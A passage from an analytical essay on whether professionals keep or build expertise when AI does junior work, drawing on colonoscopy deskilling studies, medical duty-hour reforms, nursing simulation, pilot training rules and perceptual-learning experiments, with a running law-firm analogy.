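Two later studies didn't find the same loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through about 5,000 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Mori also worked on the Polish study. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied a Japanese centre that had AI in half its examination rooms for three years.

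| Study | Doctors | When they were tested without AI | Detection without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, Poland | 19 experienced | On AI-free days over three months | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Okumura and colleagues, Japan | Number not given, novices excluded | In AI-free rooms over three years | No decline |
| Pedersen and colleagues, Norway | 6 experienced | After AI was removed | 28.3% before, 27.2% after |
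| Pedersen and colleagues, Norway | 7 less experienced | After AI was removed | 31.9% before, 36.3% after |

The Norwegian rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones because they count colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres, judged by eye. Neither Norwegian change was statistically significant. The apparent improvement among the less experienced doctors almost disappears once the analysis accounts for which doctor did each colonoscopy. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from about 28% to 23%, so the study makes a large lasting loss unlikely but can't rule out a moderate one.

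Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect may fade after AI is removed. But the Japanese doctors were also still using AI in other rooms, and their detection without it didn't decline. The results may instead differ because the researchers measured different things. If AI makes doctors overlook only the smallest growths, the Norwegian study would have missed the effect, and the Polish study would have found a fall in overall detection but no change in advanced adenomas, as it did.

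The Japanese study also has weaknesses. It covers one centre, and the team included developers of the AI system, as the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) points out. The study had no comparison centre that had never used AI, so the doctors might have improved even more without it. A letter about the study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that doctors in the rooms without AI found significantly more of the larger adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers, and proposes that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. It seems unlikely that distraction made doctors overlook half of all invasive cancers, so the patients in the two kinds of room may have differed despite the researchers' efforts to match them.

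After their Polish study, Budzyń and colleagues suspected that earlier trials had overstated AI's benefit, because the doctors working without AI in those trials had lost skill by using it at other times. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing whole hospitals. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that 42 American veterans' facilities were randomly chosen to receive AI and compared with 97 control facilities. Doctors at the facilities with AI found more adenomas, whatever their skill level. Skill loss in the comparison groups therefore can't explain all of AI's benefit, and patients could be better off overall even if doctors lose some unassisted skill, as long as the AI keeps working.

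### Keeping experts in practice

The earlier estimates of when there would be a shortage of experts assumed that nobody loses expertise before retiring. If partners who only check AI-generated lists lose their ability to diagnose mistakes within a few years, the profession could run short of capable supervisors while the number of partners is still steady. The studies of pilots make this plausible for skills that people rarely use, but the colonoscopy studies don't show that it happens to people who still do much of their work by hand.

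Refreshing an expert's skill is probably much cheaper than training a new expert. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well doctors do with and without it. A law firm could have each partner review a few contracts a month before seeing the AI system's list. Comparing the partner's findings with that list would also show whether the partner was getting worse. The simulator results suggest that the contracts should include unusual problems, because practising familiar ones may not help when something unexpected goes wrong.

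Experts who need practice may compete with beginners for the same work. A patient needs only one colonoscopy, so if AI leaves few for doctors to do unaided, a hospital has to decide whether experienced doctors or trainees do them. Contract review doesn't have this problem because a partner and an associate can read the same contract separately and compare notes, though the firm has to pay for both readings.

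### Why losing a skill differs from never forming it

Articles about medical AI often discuss losing skills and never acquiring them together. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* (2026) describes a gradual decline in doctors' skills, then warns that relying on AI may be especially harmful to early-career doctors, who fail to acquire those skills. The warning may be right, but evidence that practising doctors lose skills doesn't establish it.

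Skill loss shows that people need practice to maintain expertise, but it can't show whether junior work is the only way to build it, because researchers would find skill loss either way. Even if people could learn contract review perfectly well from old contracts and a good teacher, without ever having a junior job, they would still get worse if they stopped doing it. Similarly, someone who learned French in a classroom and someone who picked it up while working in Paris can both get rusty after years without speaking it.

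The 747 pilots had spent thousands of hours in aircraft that navigated for them, and this didn't keep their own navigation sharp. A narrower and more convincing inference is that if watching a machine isn't enough to maintain a skill, it's unlikely to be enough to build one. This is a reason to doubt that an associate who checks AI-generated lists from her first week will learn to review contracts that way, though she might still learn by practising on old ones.

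Even this inference doesn't fully follow, because the pilots who paid closest attention to the flight did better. An associate who studied each AI-generated list carefully might learn something too, especially if a partner told her what was missing from it. But she would have to learn what to look for, which the pilots already knew.

The Norwegian and Japanese results also don't show that AI is safe for beginners. The experienced doctors had learned to search the bowel long before they had AI, and they may have still been relying on that training. Similarly, Casner and colleagues found that hand-flying skills held up among pilots who had once mastered them, but warn that this may no longer be true if airlines reduce hand-flying training.

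The less experienced Norwegian doctors are the closest to beginners, but each had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study. Their final phase came about 17 months after the first, on average, and the study had no comparison group to show whether they would have improved more in that time without AI. Earlier research that Pedersen and colleagues cite found that trainees' detection rates stopped rising after about 300 colonoscopies, so some of these doctors may have had little left to learn about finding growths. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase, which makes the result less reliable.

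In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that trainees who wait for the AI to mark a growth will never learn to search for one systematically. They recommend regular training sessions without AI and studies that follow young doctors for years. A hospital could test this worry by randomly assigning new trainees to learn with AI always on or always off, then having both groups work without it after 300 colonoscopies. If the trainees who had always used AI found fewer growths, that would be evidence that they had never fully learned the skill.

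## Medical duty-hour limits as a natural experiment

A trial that follows trainees with and without AI until they become experts would take years. But American medicine cut hands-on training in 2003, when the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), which oversees residency programmes, limited residents to 80 hours of work a week. Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, has records of how hospital patients fared under doctors who trained before and after the limit. This is a natural experiment, in which a rule or event changes conditions for some people and not others, so researchers can compare them without running a trial.

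### How much training the limits removed

Residents do much of the daily work of a teaching hospital. They examine new patients, order tests, write notes, and assist at or perform operations, while a senior doctor supervises. Shifts of 30 hours used to be common. According to *Development of the individualised Comparative Effectiveness of Models Optimizing Patient Safety*, Americans began to link these hours to patient safety in 1984, the year a young woman, Libby Zion, died in a New York hospital. New York State then regulated residents' hours, but the rest of the country had no general limit until 2003.

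The 2003 rules averaged the 80-hour weekly limit over four weeks and capped single shifts at 24 hours, plus a few hours for handing over patients. In 2011 the ACGME limited first-year residents, or interns, to 16 hours at a stretch. It partly reversed that rule in 2017, as Medical Economics' *Study: Patient outcomes and care costs unaffected by residency work limits* notes, after evidence that short shifts disrupted teams and increased handovers. The weekly limit stayed at 80 hours throughout. It matters more than the shift rules for the question of how much practice doctors need, because it reduced the total amount of work they did in training.

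In *Duty Hour Reform and the Outcomes of Patients Treated by New Surgeons*, Kelz, Niknam and colleagues (2020) estimate that duty-hour limits reduced surgeons' clinical training by six months to a year. A general surgery residency lasts five years, so that is roughly 10% to 20% of it.

European doctors lost more training time, because the European Working Time Directive limits them to 48 hours a week. *An investigation into how the European Working Time Directive has affected anaesthetic training* reports that British trainees worked more than 100 hours a week under the traditional schedule. The law lowered their maximum to 58 hours in 2004, 56 in 2007 and 48 in 2009. *Maximizing time from the constraining European Working Time Directive (EWTD)* (Schimmack, Hinz and colleagues, 2014) reports an estimate by surgeons at Heidelberg that the directive reduced their trainees' surgical and clinical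 experience by 30%. At 48 hours a week, a trainee needs five years to work as many hours as an American can in a three-year residency at 80 hours a week.

The larger European reduction would be a better test than the American one if researchers could measure it equally well. But not all countries applied the limit on time. Greece had not done so by June 2010, ten months after the deadline, according to *Burnout and training satisfaction of medical residents in Greece*. Some specialties may also have lengthened their training to compensate. The best evidence on how capable trainees became as doctors comes from the American reduction.

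### New internists and their patients

Jena, Farid and colleagues (2019), in *Association of residency work hour reform with long term quality and costs*, studied general internists, who treat adults in hospital without operating on them. Their data covered 485,685 hospital admissions between 2000 and 2012, from a random 20% sample of Medicare patients aged 65 or over. They compared internists who were in their first year after residency before the end of 2006 with those who were in their first year after that date. The later group had spent all three years of residency under the 80-hour limit.

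Hospital care improved over those years, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have favored the later group. The researchers therefore also looked at internists in their tenth year of practice, who had all trained under the old system. Better treatments and new digital tools would have helped both the new and the tenth-year doctors (Harvard Gazette, 2019). If shorter hours made new doctors worse, their patients' results should have improved less than those of the tenth-year doctors' patients.

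| | New internists, 2000–06 | New internists, 2007–12 | Tenth-year internists, 2000–06 | Tenth-year internists, 2007–12 | Adjusted difference in change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who died within 30 days | 10.6% | 9.6% | 11.2% | 10.6% | −0.1 points |
| Patients readmitted within 30 days | 20.4% | 20.4% | 20.1% | 20.5% | +0.1 points |
| Medicare Part B spending per admission | $1,161 | $1,267 | $1,331 | $1,599 | −$46 |

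None of the three differences is statistically significant. The margin of error runs from a fall of 0.8 percentage points to a rise of 0.6 for deaths, and from a fall of 0.9 to a rise of 1.1 for readmissions. Jena and colleagues also looked separately at the sickest patients, for whom one small mistake could be fatal, and found no effect on their mortality either.

These data rule out a large harm. The best estimate is slightly below zero, and the margin of error allows a rise of at most 0.6 points. A rise of that size would still mean about 840 extra deaths among the new internists' patients in the later period, or roughly 4,200 among all the Medicare patients from whom the researchers drew their 20% sample. The true effect of a full residency under the limit could be a little larger than the estimate, because the earlier group included doctors who finished in 2004 or 2005 and had already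 spent a year or two under the new rules.

An earlier study using the same method, *Exposing physicians to reduced residency work hours did not adversely affect patient outcomes after residency*, covered nearly all hospital stays in Florida from 2000 to 2009. It counted how many years of residency each doctor had spent under the limit, and also found no harm.

Deaths are an insensitive measure of a doctor's skill, though. Before the reform, first-year internists' patients died slightly less often than tenth-year internists' patients (10.6% against 11.2%, without adjusting for how ill they were). If ten years of practice doesn't visibly lower the death rate, losing several months of training probably wouldn't visibly raise it. Many elderly patients die whatever their doctor does, and nurses, pharmacists and specialists catch some of a new doctor's mistakes. Other mistakes, such as overlooking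 a small shadow on a chest scan, may do no harm for years, so they wouldn't affect deaths within thirty days.

Readers raised other objections in the online responses to *Association of residency work hour reform with long term quality and costs* (2019). One complained that the statistical analysis allowed for similarities between patients at the same hospital but not between patients of the same doctor. That omission could make the margin of error too narrow, but allowing for similarities within a hospital usually covers those within a doctor's practice too, provided each doctor works at one hospital. Another reader pointed out that internists depend less on dexterity than surgeons do. He also thought a study of 80-hour weeks was irrelevant to doctors in Britain, where the limit is 48 hours.

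### Two trials of longer shifts

Two randomised trials, FIRST and iCOMPARE, tested longer shifts within an 80-hour week. They did not test whether doctors can train on fewer hours, although people who discuss duty hours often cite them as further evidence for this. FIRST assigned 118 general surgery programmes, and iCOMPARE 63 internal medicine programmes, to either the 2011 rules or flexible rules with no limit on shift length. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Longer Work Shifts by Residents Don’t Raise Risk to Patients* explains that iCOMPARE allowed longer shifts without raising the weekly total. The law firm equivalent would be to have an associate read forty contracts in either two very long days or four ordinary ones.

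Both groups of residents in the iCOMPARE trial had the same limit on weekly hours, so it makes sense that they learned about the same amount. They spent similar amounts of time on patient care and education and got similar exam scores, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Education Outcomes in a Duty-Hour Flexibility Trial in Internal Medicine* (2018). The exam is a national test that residents take in their second year, according to the American Hospital Association. It covers medical knowledge, so the scores are weak evidence of practical skill.

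The trials' main results concern patients whom residents treated during the trials under senior doctors' supervision. In iCOMPARE, 30-day mortality went from 12.6% to 12.5% in the flexible programmes and from 12.7% to 12.2% in the standard ones. The researchers had decided in advance to treat the flexible rules as no worse if they could rule out a difference of a full percentage point, which they narrowly did. *Patient Safety under Flexible and Standard Duty-Hour Rules* (Landrigan and Czeisler, 2019) called that threshold unreasonable because it would tolerate a rise in mortality from 12.5% to 13.5%. Resolving this dispute would help establish whether tired interns endanger patients, but it wouldn't show how good those interns became.

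The trials still show why weaker studies can mislead. Daitch, Poran and Leibovici (2025), in *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency on patients*, reviewed 108 studies of shorter shifts, only eight of them randomised. Across the studies of shifts of 16 hours or less, patients' odds of dying were 16% lower with the shorter shifts, but the randomised trials of shorter shifts found no reduction in deaths. Hospitals were getting safer anyway during these years, so in a simple before-and-after comparison the improvement can look like an effect of the new rule. The same problem could hide a harm to training, which is why the comparison with senior doctors matters so much in the study by Jena and colleagues.

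### Fewer operations and less independence

Surgery is a harder test, because a surgeon has to train her hands as well as her judgement. An internist can learn something about a rare disease by reading, but a surgical resident can't make up for a missed operation that way.

Surgical residents keep a log of the operations they take part in. Daitch and colleagues combined six studies of general surgery residents and estimated that the number of operations fell by 0.65 standard deviations after shifts got shorter. The drop isn't statistically significant, because the margin of error just includes zero, but it isn't small. If the numbers follow a bell curve, the average resident before the change logged more operations than about 74% of residents after it. In other surgical specialties, ten studies reported a decrease, eight found no significant change, and three found an increase.

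Most European studies report a large drop in operating experience, according to *A EWTD Compliant Rotation Schedule Which Protects Elective Training Opportunities Is Safe*. It warns that many rely on trainees' own impressions or on old logbooks and ignore other causes. If a hospital doubles its number of trainees, for example, each gets fewer operations even if nobody's hours change. *Analysing the operative experience of basic surgical trainees in Ireland* concluded from logbooks that Irish hospitals still had enough cases for trainees to gain adequate experience.

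Two residents who have each logged 800 operations may differ greatly in skill, and one of them may have spent most of those operations holding a retractor. Surgical educators therefore look at independence as well as case counts, meaning how much of an operation a resident performs without the senior surgeon guiding or taking over. Kelz and colleagues cite research that found residents had limited independence after the reform, and that operating experience varied more from one resident to the next. Independence is partly a sign of competence, because surgeons let capable residents do more. But a surgeon may also take over because of a tight schedule or worries about a lawsuit, so a loss of independence doesn't prove that residents became less skilled.

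Shorter hours may also have reduced the feedback residents get. Daitch and colleagues describe a study by Maxwell and colleagues in which, after the European limit took effect, fewer residents followed up on patients they had operated on. A resident who goes home before a wound starts to leak may never learn that her stitches were too loose. If Bainbridge is right about how people learn, losing that feedback could matter as much as missing the operation.

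### Examinations and opinions

Examinations measure competence more directly, but mostly the part that a candidate can write down or explain. New surgeons in the United States become board-certified by passing written and oral examinations. Kelz and colleagues cite two studies that found higher failure rates after the reform, one of them on the oral examination for orthopaedic surgeons who specialise in the spine.

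Their own data support the same conclusion. Of the operations that new surgeons performed, 79% were done by board-certified surgeons before the reform and 70% afterwards. Among experienced surgeons, the share rose from 89% to 93%. New surgeons may have failed the examinations more often or taken them later. Failure rates also depend on how hard an examination is and who takes it. Residents' test scores hardly changed in most of the studies that Daitch and colleagues reviewed. One study found an improvement and another a small decline.

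The most alarming figures come from a survey of doctors who run fellowships, the further specialised training that many surgeons now do after residency. According to Kelz and colleagues, these doctors reported that 30% of new surgeons couldn't perform a common, simple procedure independently when they arrived, and that 66% couldn't operate unsupervised for 30 minutes of a major procedure. These results fit the view that residents now get too little practice.

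But the survey measured fellowship directors' opinions rather than surgeons' test performance. It came out in 2013, ten years after the reform, so it can't show whether directors would have been any happier with the fellows of 1995. Directors who trained on much longer weeks may also remember themselves as more capable than they were. Still, unlike examiners, they see new surgeons at work every day.

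Interviews have the same weakness. Wyman, Huynh and Owers (2022), in *The European Working Time Directive*, interviewed nine senior general surgeons at one British hospital, who felt that the 48-hour week had affected surgical training and patient care. Their accounts can help explain how a shorter week might harm training, for instance by making it harder for a trainee to be present when an interesting case comes in, but can't show that surgeons trained under it are worse.

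### Slower surgeons, but no more deaths

Kelz and colleagues instead looked at what happened to surgeons' patients, using Medicare records of 1.48 million general and orthopaedic operations from 1999 to 2003 and from 2009 to 2013. The surgeons counted as new were in their first three years of independent practice, and those in the later period had done their whole residency under the 80-hour limit.

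New surgeons treat sicker patients than experienced surgeons do, so the researchers couldn't simply compare death rates. Emergencies made up about half of the new surgeons' cases and about a quarter of the experienced surgeons'. The researchers therefore paired each new surgeon with an experienced one at the same hospital who did similar operations. They then randomly chose ten of the new surgeon's patients and matched each to one of the experienced surgeon's patients who had the same operation and was similar in age and health.

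Before the reform, 7.0% of new surgeons' patients died within 30 days, compared with 6.3% of the matched patients. Afterwards the rates were 6.2% and 5.9%. The gap narrowed, but this could be due to chance. The margin of error includes a 5% increase in the odds of death, or about three additional deaths per thousand patients, so this study, like the one of internists, rules out a large harm but not a small one.

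Kelz and colleagues also found no change in failure to rescue, meaning death after a complication. Among the outcomes in these studies, rescue is the closest parallel to supervising AI, because someone has to notice that a patient is getting worse, work out why, and step in. But a nurse may spot the fever and an intensive care team may treat it, so a hospital can have good rescue rates even if its new surgeons are slow to recognise complications.

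Other results did get worse. Relative to experienced surgeons, new surgeons who trained under the limit used nine more minutes of anaesthesia per operation than those who trained before it. Their patients also had 8% higher odds of an unusually long stay and cost $255 more to treat. The anaesthesia estimate is the most precise, with a margin of about a minute either way.

One would expect surgeons with less practice to operate more slowly. They can do the operation safely but have to think about steps that a more practised surgeon does automatically. However, surgery also changed between the two periods, for example with the spread of keyhole bowel operations, and experienced surgeons may have adapted more quickly. Kelz and colleagues suggest another reason for the longer stays. Newer training puts more emphasis on how the whole hospital works, so new surgeons may keep patients in longer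 to avoid readmissions. In general surgery, new surgeons did have relatively fewer readmissions after the reform, but this was because the experienced surgeons' rate rose.

Kelz and colleagues deliberately didn't account for fellowships, which surgeons often do before they practise independently. A surgeon who loses a year of hands-on work in residency but then spends a year or two as a fellow may start her career with as much practice as her predecessors. If so, the good results would show that the profession replaced the lost practice, not that surgeons didn't need it. Researchers could check this by comparing surgeons from the two periods who went straight into practice after residency.

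In the earlier period, the experienced surgeons had been in practice for about 19 years and the new surgeons for less than two, yet the extra experience lowered the death rate by only 0.7 percentage points. People probably learn faster in residency than in their fifteenth year of practice, so losing a year of residency could matter more than losing a later year. Even so, detecting that year's effect on deaths would take an enormous study, whereas smaller differences can show up in operating times and costs.

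### Fewer hours or no such work at all

The duty-hour studies provide good evidence about the effects of cutting junior work by 10 to 20 percent, as happened in American surgery, but almost none about the effects of eliminating it. Suppose a first-year associate used to read 400 contracts a year. A cut of that size would leave her with 320 to 360, but if an AI system did the first reading of every contract, she would read none.

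This matters because people usually learn less from each additional round of practice. If trainees' detection rates in colonoscopy level off after about 300 procedures, as earlier research suggests, a trainee who does 400 instead of 500 would lose little on that measure, while one who does only 50 without AI might never get near the others' level. So even if the loss from a 15% cut is too small to measure, we can't conclude that a cut six times as large would also do little harm.

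The hours that residents lost may also have been among their least useful, since some came at the end of very long shifts. After 17 to 19 hours without sleep, people perform about as badly as with a blood alcohol level of 0.05%, according to the study of anaesthetic trainees. They probably learn badly too. Kelz and colleagues write that hospitals hired extra support staff and that residency programmes became less inefficient. If the support staff took over tasks like chasing test results, residents could lose many hours of work but little practice in medicine. Better-rested residents may even have learned more from each remaining hour, which would hide any loss from working fewer hours.

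There is little direct evidence, however, of which hours residents lost. Daitch and colleagues cite an earlier review by Awan and colleagues, which found that junior residents got less surgical experience and senior residents took on more clinical responsibility. That sounds more like a delay in training than the removal of useless chores. A delay does less damage if residents catch up before they qualify.

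Firms give AI the tasks it does cheaply and well, regardless of how tired a trainee is or how much she would learn from doing them. Those tasks may include the ones that teach the most.

Residents also kept doing every kind of task. A surgical resident on an 80-hour week still opened patients up, found the source of the bleeding, and closed them again, though less often. Someone who has done each step a few dozen times can refresh or extend the skill later, but a trainee whose AI system always does one of the steps may never do it. Trainees in robotic surgery are a closer parallel than residents on shorter weeks, because a single surgeon at a console can operate without them.

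The economic pressures also differ, because shorter hours didn't make residents' work less valuable. Hospitals had to pay other people to do what residents no longer had time for, and one doctor who responded to the study by Jena and colleagues cites an estimate of $1.6 billion for the cost of the reductions. So hospitals still had good reason to take on residents, unlike the employers in Garicano and Rayo's model. The ACGME could also set the same limit for every programme in the country and keep checking what residents learned. Law firms and software companies have no comparable body to decide how much junior work must remain.

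The American evidence undermines the idea that experts need as much junior work as their profession has traditionally required. Senior doctors warned that new ones would be unprepared, but patient records show no detectable increase in deaths. A law firm that replaced a fifth of its associates' contract reviews with AI could reasonably expect them to become competent partners, though perhaps slightly slower ones. It would have less reason for confidence if that fifth included every contract of a certain type.

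Kelz and colleagues suggest that others use their method to evaluate future changes in training. Researchers could, for example, compare doctors from residency programmes that adopted AI early with doctors from programmes that adopted it late, looking only at patients they treated without AI. But Jena and colleagues published their national results in 2019, 16 years after the ACGME introduced its limit. On the same timescale, if AI starts to remove a kind of junior work in 2026, equally good evidence on experts trained without that work might not arrive until about 2042.

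## Simulators, worked examples and other substitutes for real work

The ACGME cut residents' hours without saying what should replace the lost practice. In a trial at ten American nursing schools, by contrast, some students spent half their clinical hours with simulated patients instead of real ones. If beginners can learn a job only by doing junior work, those students should have become worse nurses.

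### Nursing students on simulated wards

The National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN), which represents the bodies that license American nurses, wanted to know how much simulation those bodies should allow. For *The NCSBN National Simulation Study*, Hayden, Smiley and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 847 students to three groups for two years of clinical courses. In a typical simulation, two students cared for a mannequin or an actor while the rest of their group watched. A trained staff member then led a discussion of what the two had done.

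| Share of clinical hours in simulation | Up to 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the licensing exam first time | 88.4% | 85.5% | 87.1% |
| Managers' rating out of 10 after six weeks at work | 7.9 | 8.2 | 8.0 |
| Managers' rating out of 10 after six months | 8.6 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| Had run a shift as charge nurse within six months | 20% | 13% | 5% |
| Withdrew from the study | 9% | 12% | 19% |

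The exam results and managers' ratings show no significant differences between the groups. With about 210 students per group taking the exam, the true pass rate with 50% simulation could be from about 8 points lower to 5 points higher than with 10%. The ratings are weaker evidence. Managers could know which group a nurse had been in, and they received the survey from the nurses, so weaker nurses may not have forwarded it. More students also dropped out of the 50% group, mostly because they no longer wanted to take part. If those students had learned the least from simulation, their leaving inflated the group's results.

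The charge-nurse figures are the closest to a measure of supervision, because a charge nurse oversees the other nurses on a shift. The difference is statistically significant and favors the nurses who had less simulation. Employers may have had less confidence in nurses who had spent less time with patients. But Hayden and colleagues couldn't account for differences between workplaces, and more of the 50% group worked in cities, where hospitals may have more experienced nurses to put in charge. The researchers also made dozens of comparisons, so a few significant differences were likely to arise by chance.

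A student who treats a mannequin gets hands-on practice, but she isn't doing junior work, because no patient gets care. The trial is therefore good evidence that simulated practice can replace some junior work, but it didn't test whether people can do without practice. Every student also spent at least half of her clinical hours with real patients and then started a junior job.

It's surprising that the students did so well, since they often played the nurse for only 15 to 30 minutes a day and watched for the rest. They may have learned a lot from watching and from the discussions, or the hospital placements may not have been very good. Hayden and colleagues write that some hospitals let students only observe, so an hour of simulation may have replaced an hour with no hands-on practice.

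Prothero, Abdulmohdi and colleagues reviewed 42 studies in *The Effectiveness of Simulation-Based Versus Patient-Based Clinical Education in Nursing* (2026) and report that simulation was at least as good as teaching with patients in all of them. But their table includes an exception, a small Turkish study in which students who practised on patients had a median practical-skill score of 89, compared with 73 for those in a skills laboratory. Prothero and colleagues rate the evidence as very low quality and suspect that some unfavourable results went unpublished. None of the studies measured what happened to patients.

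### Pilots who need 1,500 hours

Aviation regulators have disagreed about how much real flying a new airline pilot needs. In 2006 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air travel, created the multi-crew pilot licence, which qualifies people to fly airliners as co-pilots. It requires at least 240 hours of training, most of which can take place in simulators.

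After a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo in 2009, the US Congress instead required co-pilots to have 1,500 flight hours, when they had typically started with about 300. Military pilots need only 750, and graduates of approved college courses need 1,000 or 1,250. The accident investigators hadn't recommended the 1,500 hours, according to Halldale's *Can We End The 1500-Hour Charade?*, an opinion piece in the trade press. The piece also says the training industry had no scientific studies to show Congress how many flight hours a simulator could replace.

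*Pilot Source Study 2018* (Smith, Smith and colleagues, 2020) examined the records of 9,776 pilots hired by five regional airlines between 2015 and 2018. It looked at how many pilots completed their airline's initial training and how many extra sessions they needed. Pilots with 1,500 flight hours or fewer were among the groups that did best.

This doesn't mean that flying makes people worse pilots, because airlines could hire pilots with fewer than 1,500 hours only if they had trained in the military or on an approved college course. One of the researchers similarly said in *Mind the Gap*, from the regional airlines' trade association (RAA), that pilots with fewer hours have often had more structured training. They also tend to be younger and to have left college more recently.

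Before the rule, airlines could hire people with very few hours, so earlier rounds of the study offer a better comparison, but their results conflict. Among pilots hired from 2005 to 2009, those with 501 to 1,000 hours did better than those with fewer or more. In a second round, at seven other airlines, pilots with 501 to 1,000 hours needed more extra training, and those with 1,001 to 1,500 did well. Many of the hours are the pilots' own estimates. The study also comes from the board that accredits college flight courses, and graduates of those courses did well in it.

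Success in training isn't the same as safety. ALPA (2026), the pilots' union, credits the rule with transforming airline safety. But The Air Current points out that the same law also led to new requirements for training pilots to recognise and recover from stalls, so we can't tell from the safety record which change helped.

Four in five of the pilots in the 2018 data had worked as flying instructors, and that experience predicted success in training even after accounting for other differences. An instructor watches a student fly and corrects mistakes, which is a kind of supervision. So people may be able to learn from supervising, although an instructor already knows how to fly and takes the controls when necessary.

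### Studying solutions

A law firm could instead give its trainees worked examples, which are problems with their solutions written out. One might be a supply agreement with a partner's notes on each risky clause and why it matters. Beginners often learn more from studying worked examples than from attempting the problems themselves. A beginner who attempts a problem spends most of her attention looking for something to try. Clerjuste, Chawla and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Meta-Analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* that studying a solution lets her concentrate on the features and steps that matter.

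The advantage shrinks as people improve and can turn into a disadvantage, which psychologists call the expertise reversal effect. According to *The Expertise Reversal Effect (2003)*, a blog summary of the paper of that name, people who already know the steps still have to read the explanation, which distracts them from the problem. *Educational Implications of Expertise Reversal Effects in Learning and Performance* (2012) describes the same pattern among technical trainees. *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, a Learning and the Brain post about a meta-analysis, recommends giving beginners more structure and advanced students less. The post also reports that the effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in language and the humanities. The effect may therefore be weaker in contract law than in engineering.

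These findings seem to contradict the Trio trial, where programmers with AI could get a full solution but learned less. However, nothing made them study the solution, and most were experienced, so they may have been past the stage when worked examples help most.

AI output is a poor worked example in other ways too. A teacher chooses examples that are correct and illustrate a point. An AI system's list of risky clauses may be wrong, and a beginner can't tell when it is. If the list omits the worthless liability cap, the associate may learn to overlook such caps. The list may also leave out the reasoning.

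A trainee could still learn from flawed output if someone told her where the flaw was. *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (2025) combines 42 papers on learning from other people's mistakes and highlights how teachers design exercises that ask learners to explain the error. A partner could give the trainee an AI-generated list, tell her that it misses something on page 12, and ask her why the cap fails.

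The reversal effect suggests this should be only a first stage. An associate might begin by studying lists a partner has corrected, and later review contracts herself before seeing any list. If she spends five years reading AI output, she is using a beginner's method long after it stopped being the best one for her.

### A thousand hip X-rays in under an hour

Perceptual training is a more direct way to teach people to spot errors. Learners judge many cases and find out after each one whether they were right. *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs* (Chen, HolcDorf and colleagues, 2017) tested this on 142 people with no medical training, mostly undergraduates. Without being taught any rules, the participants looked at hip X-rays, half of which contained a fracture, and pressed a key to say whether they saw one. When they were wrong, the image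 came back with arrows pointing to any fracture. Surgeons had confirmed every fracture, so the feedback was reliable.

In the two experiments with a test before training, participants started at 56% accuracy, barely better than guessing. Chen and colleagues then varied the training from 200 to 1,280 images. They estimate that the five best participants needed 1,121 images, or about 52 minutes, to match qualified radiologists with an average of 8.5 years' experience. To keep lucky guesses from inflating the top scores, they picked the top five on the first half of the final test and scored them on the second half.

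The average participant never caught up even with first- and second-year residents. Chen and colleagues compare the best five participants with radiologists because hospitals also select radiologists for ability, but a hospital can't know in advance which applicants would be in the top five. The comparison included only five radiologists and five residents. *Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs* also notes that the participants did better than chance before any training, so hip fractures may be unusually easy to see.

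Even so, the experiment weakens the argument that people can pick up tacit knowledge only over years on the job, which has been used to support the third premise. The best participants learned to recognise fractures in an hour, from examples and corrections alone. Chen and colleagues describe similar but smaller gains in other fields. Medical students, for instance, became about 13% more accurate at recognising diseased skin under a microscope after a median of 15 minutes of training.

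Contracts take longer to judge than X-rays. At three hours each, 1,121 contracts would take more than a year and a half of full-time work. If a firm cut them into extracts that take two minutes each, a trainee could judge 1,121 extracts in about a week. But if an extract shows the cap next to the definition that defeats it, the trainee no longer has to search for the connection, which is the hardest part. The X-rays had the same limitation, because the researchers had cropped them to show only the hip.

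### What effective practice needs

Taken together, these studies suggest that practice works best when:

1. The learner sees many cases, including ordinary ones. Chen's participants did worse when they trained only on difficult images.
2. She commits to an answer before she sees the right one, at least once she is past the stage of studying worked examples.
3. She finds out soon afterwards whether she was right, from a source that really knows.
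4. She gets less guidance as she improves.

None of the studies removed these features one at a time, so nobody knows how much each contributes. Chen's participants kept improving during the final test, when they got no feedback, so they may have learned something just from seeing more images.

An associate who approves AI-generated lists all day sees many cases, but she sees the AI's answer before forming her own and may never learn what they both missed. Junior work doesn't guarantee feedback either, since a partner may be too busy to comment on an associate's notes. A firm could therefore build practice sessions that teach more per hour than the junior work they replace.

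A trainee who knows those sessions are exercises may be less careful because no client can lose money, or more careful because she expects to find a fault. Faults may also be much rarer in real work, and people tend to miss a larger share of them when they are rare. Half of the hip X-rays showed a fracture, whereas a good AI system might make a serious mistake in one contract out of a hundred.

Bainbridge pointed out that simulations also can't include unknown faults. An archive of old contracts is worse, because if every lawyer who read a contract missed the worthless cap, the archive lists the contract as sound and a trainee who objects to the cap is told she's wrong. The mistakes in old contracts are also human ones, so the firm would have to collect AI errors separately and update the collection with each new system.

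Finally, practice on other companies' contracts can't teach an associate which risks her own client refuses to accept, or whom to ask about an odd clause. She could learn both on the job afterwards, as the nurses presumably learned the habits of their wards. A firm that used these substitutes would still need some junior work from each trainee, but perhaps two years of it instead of five.

### Who would pay

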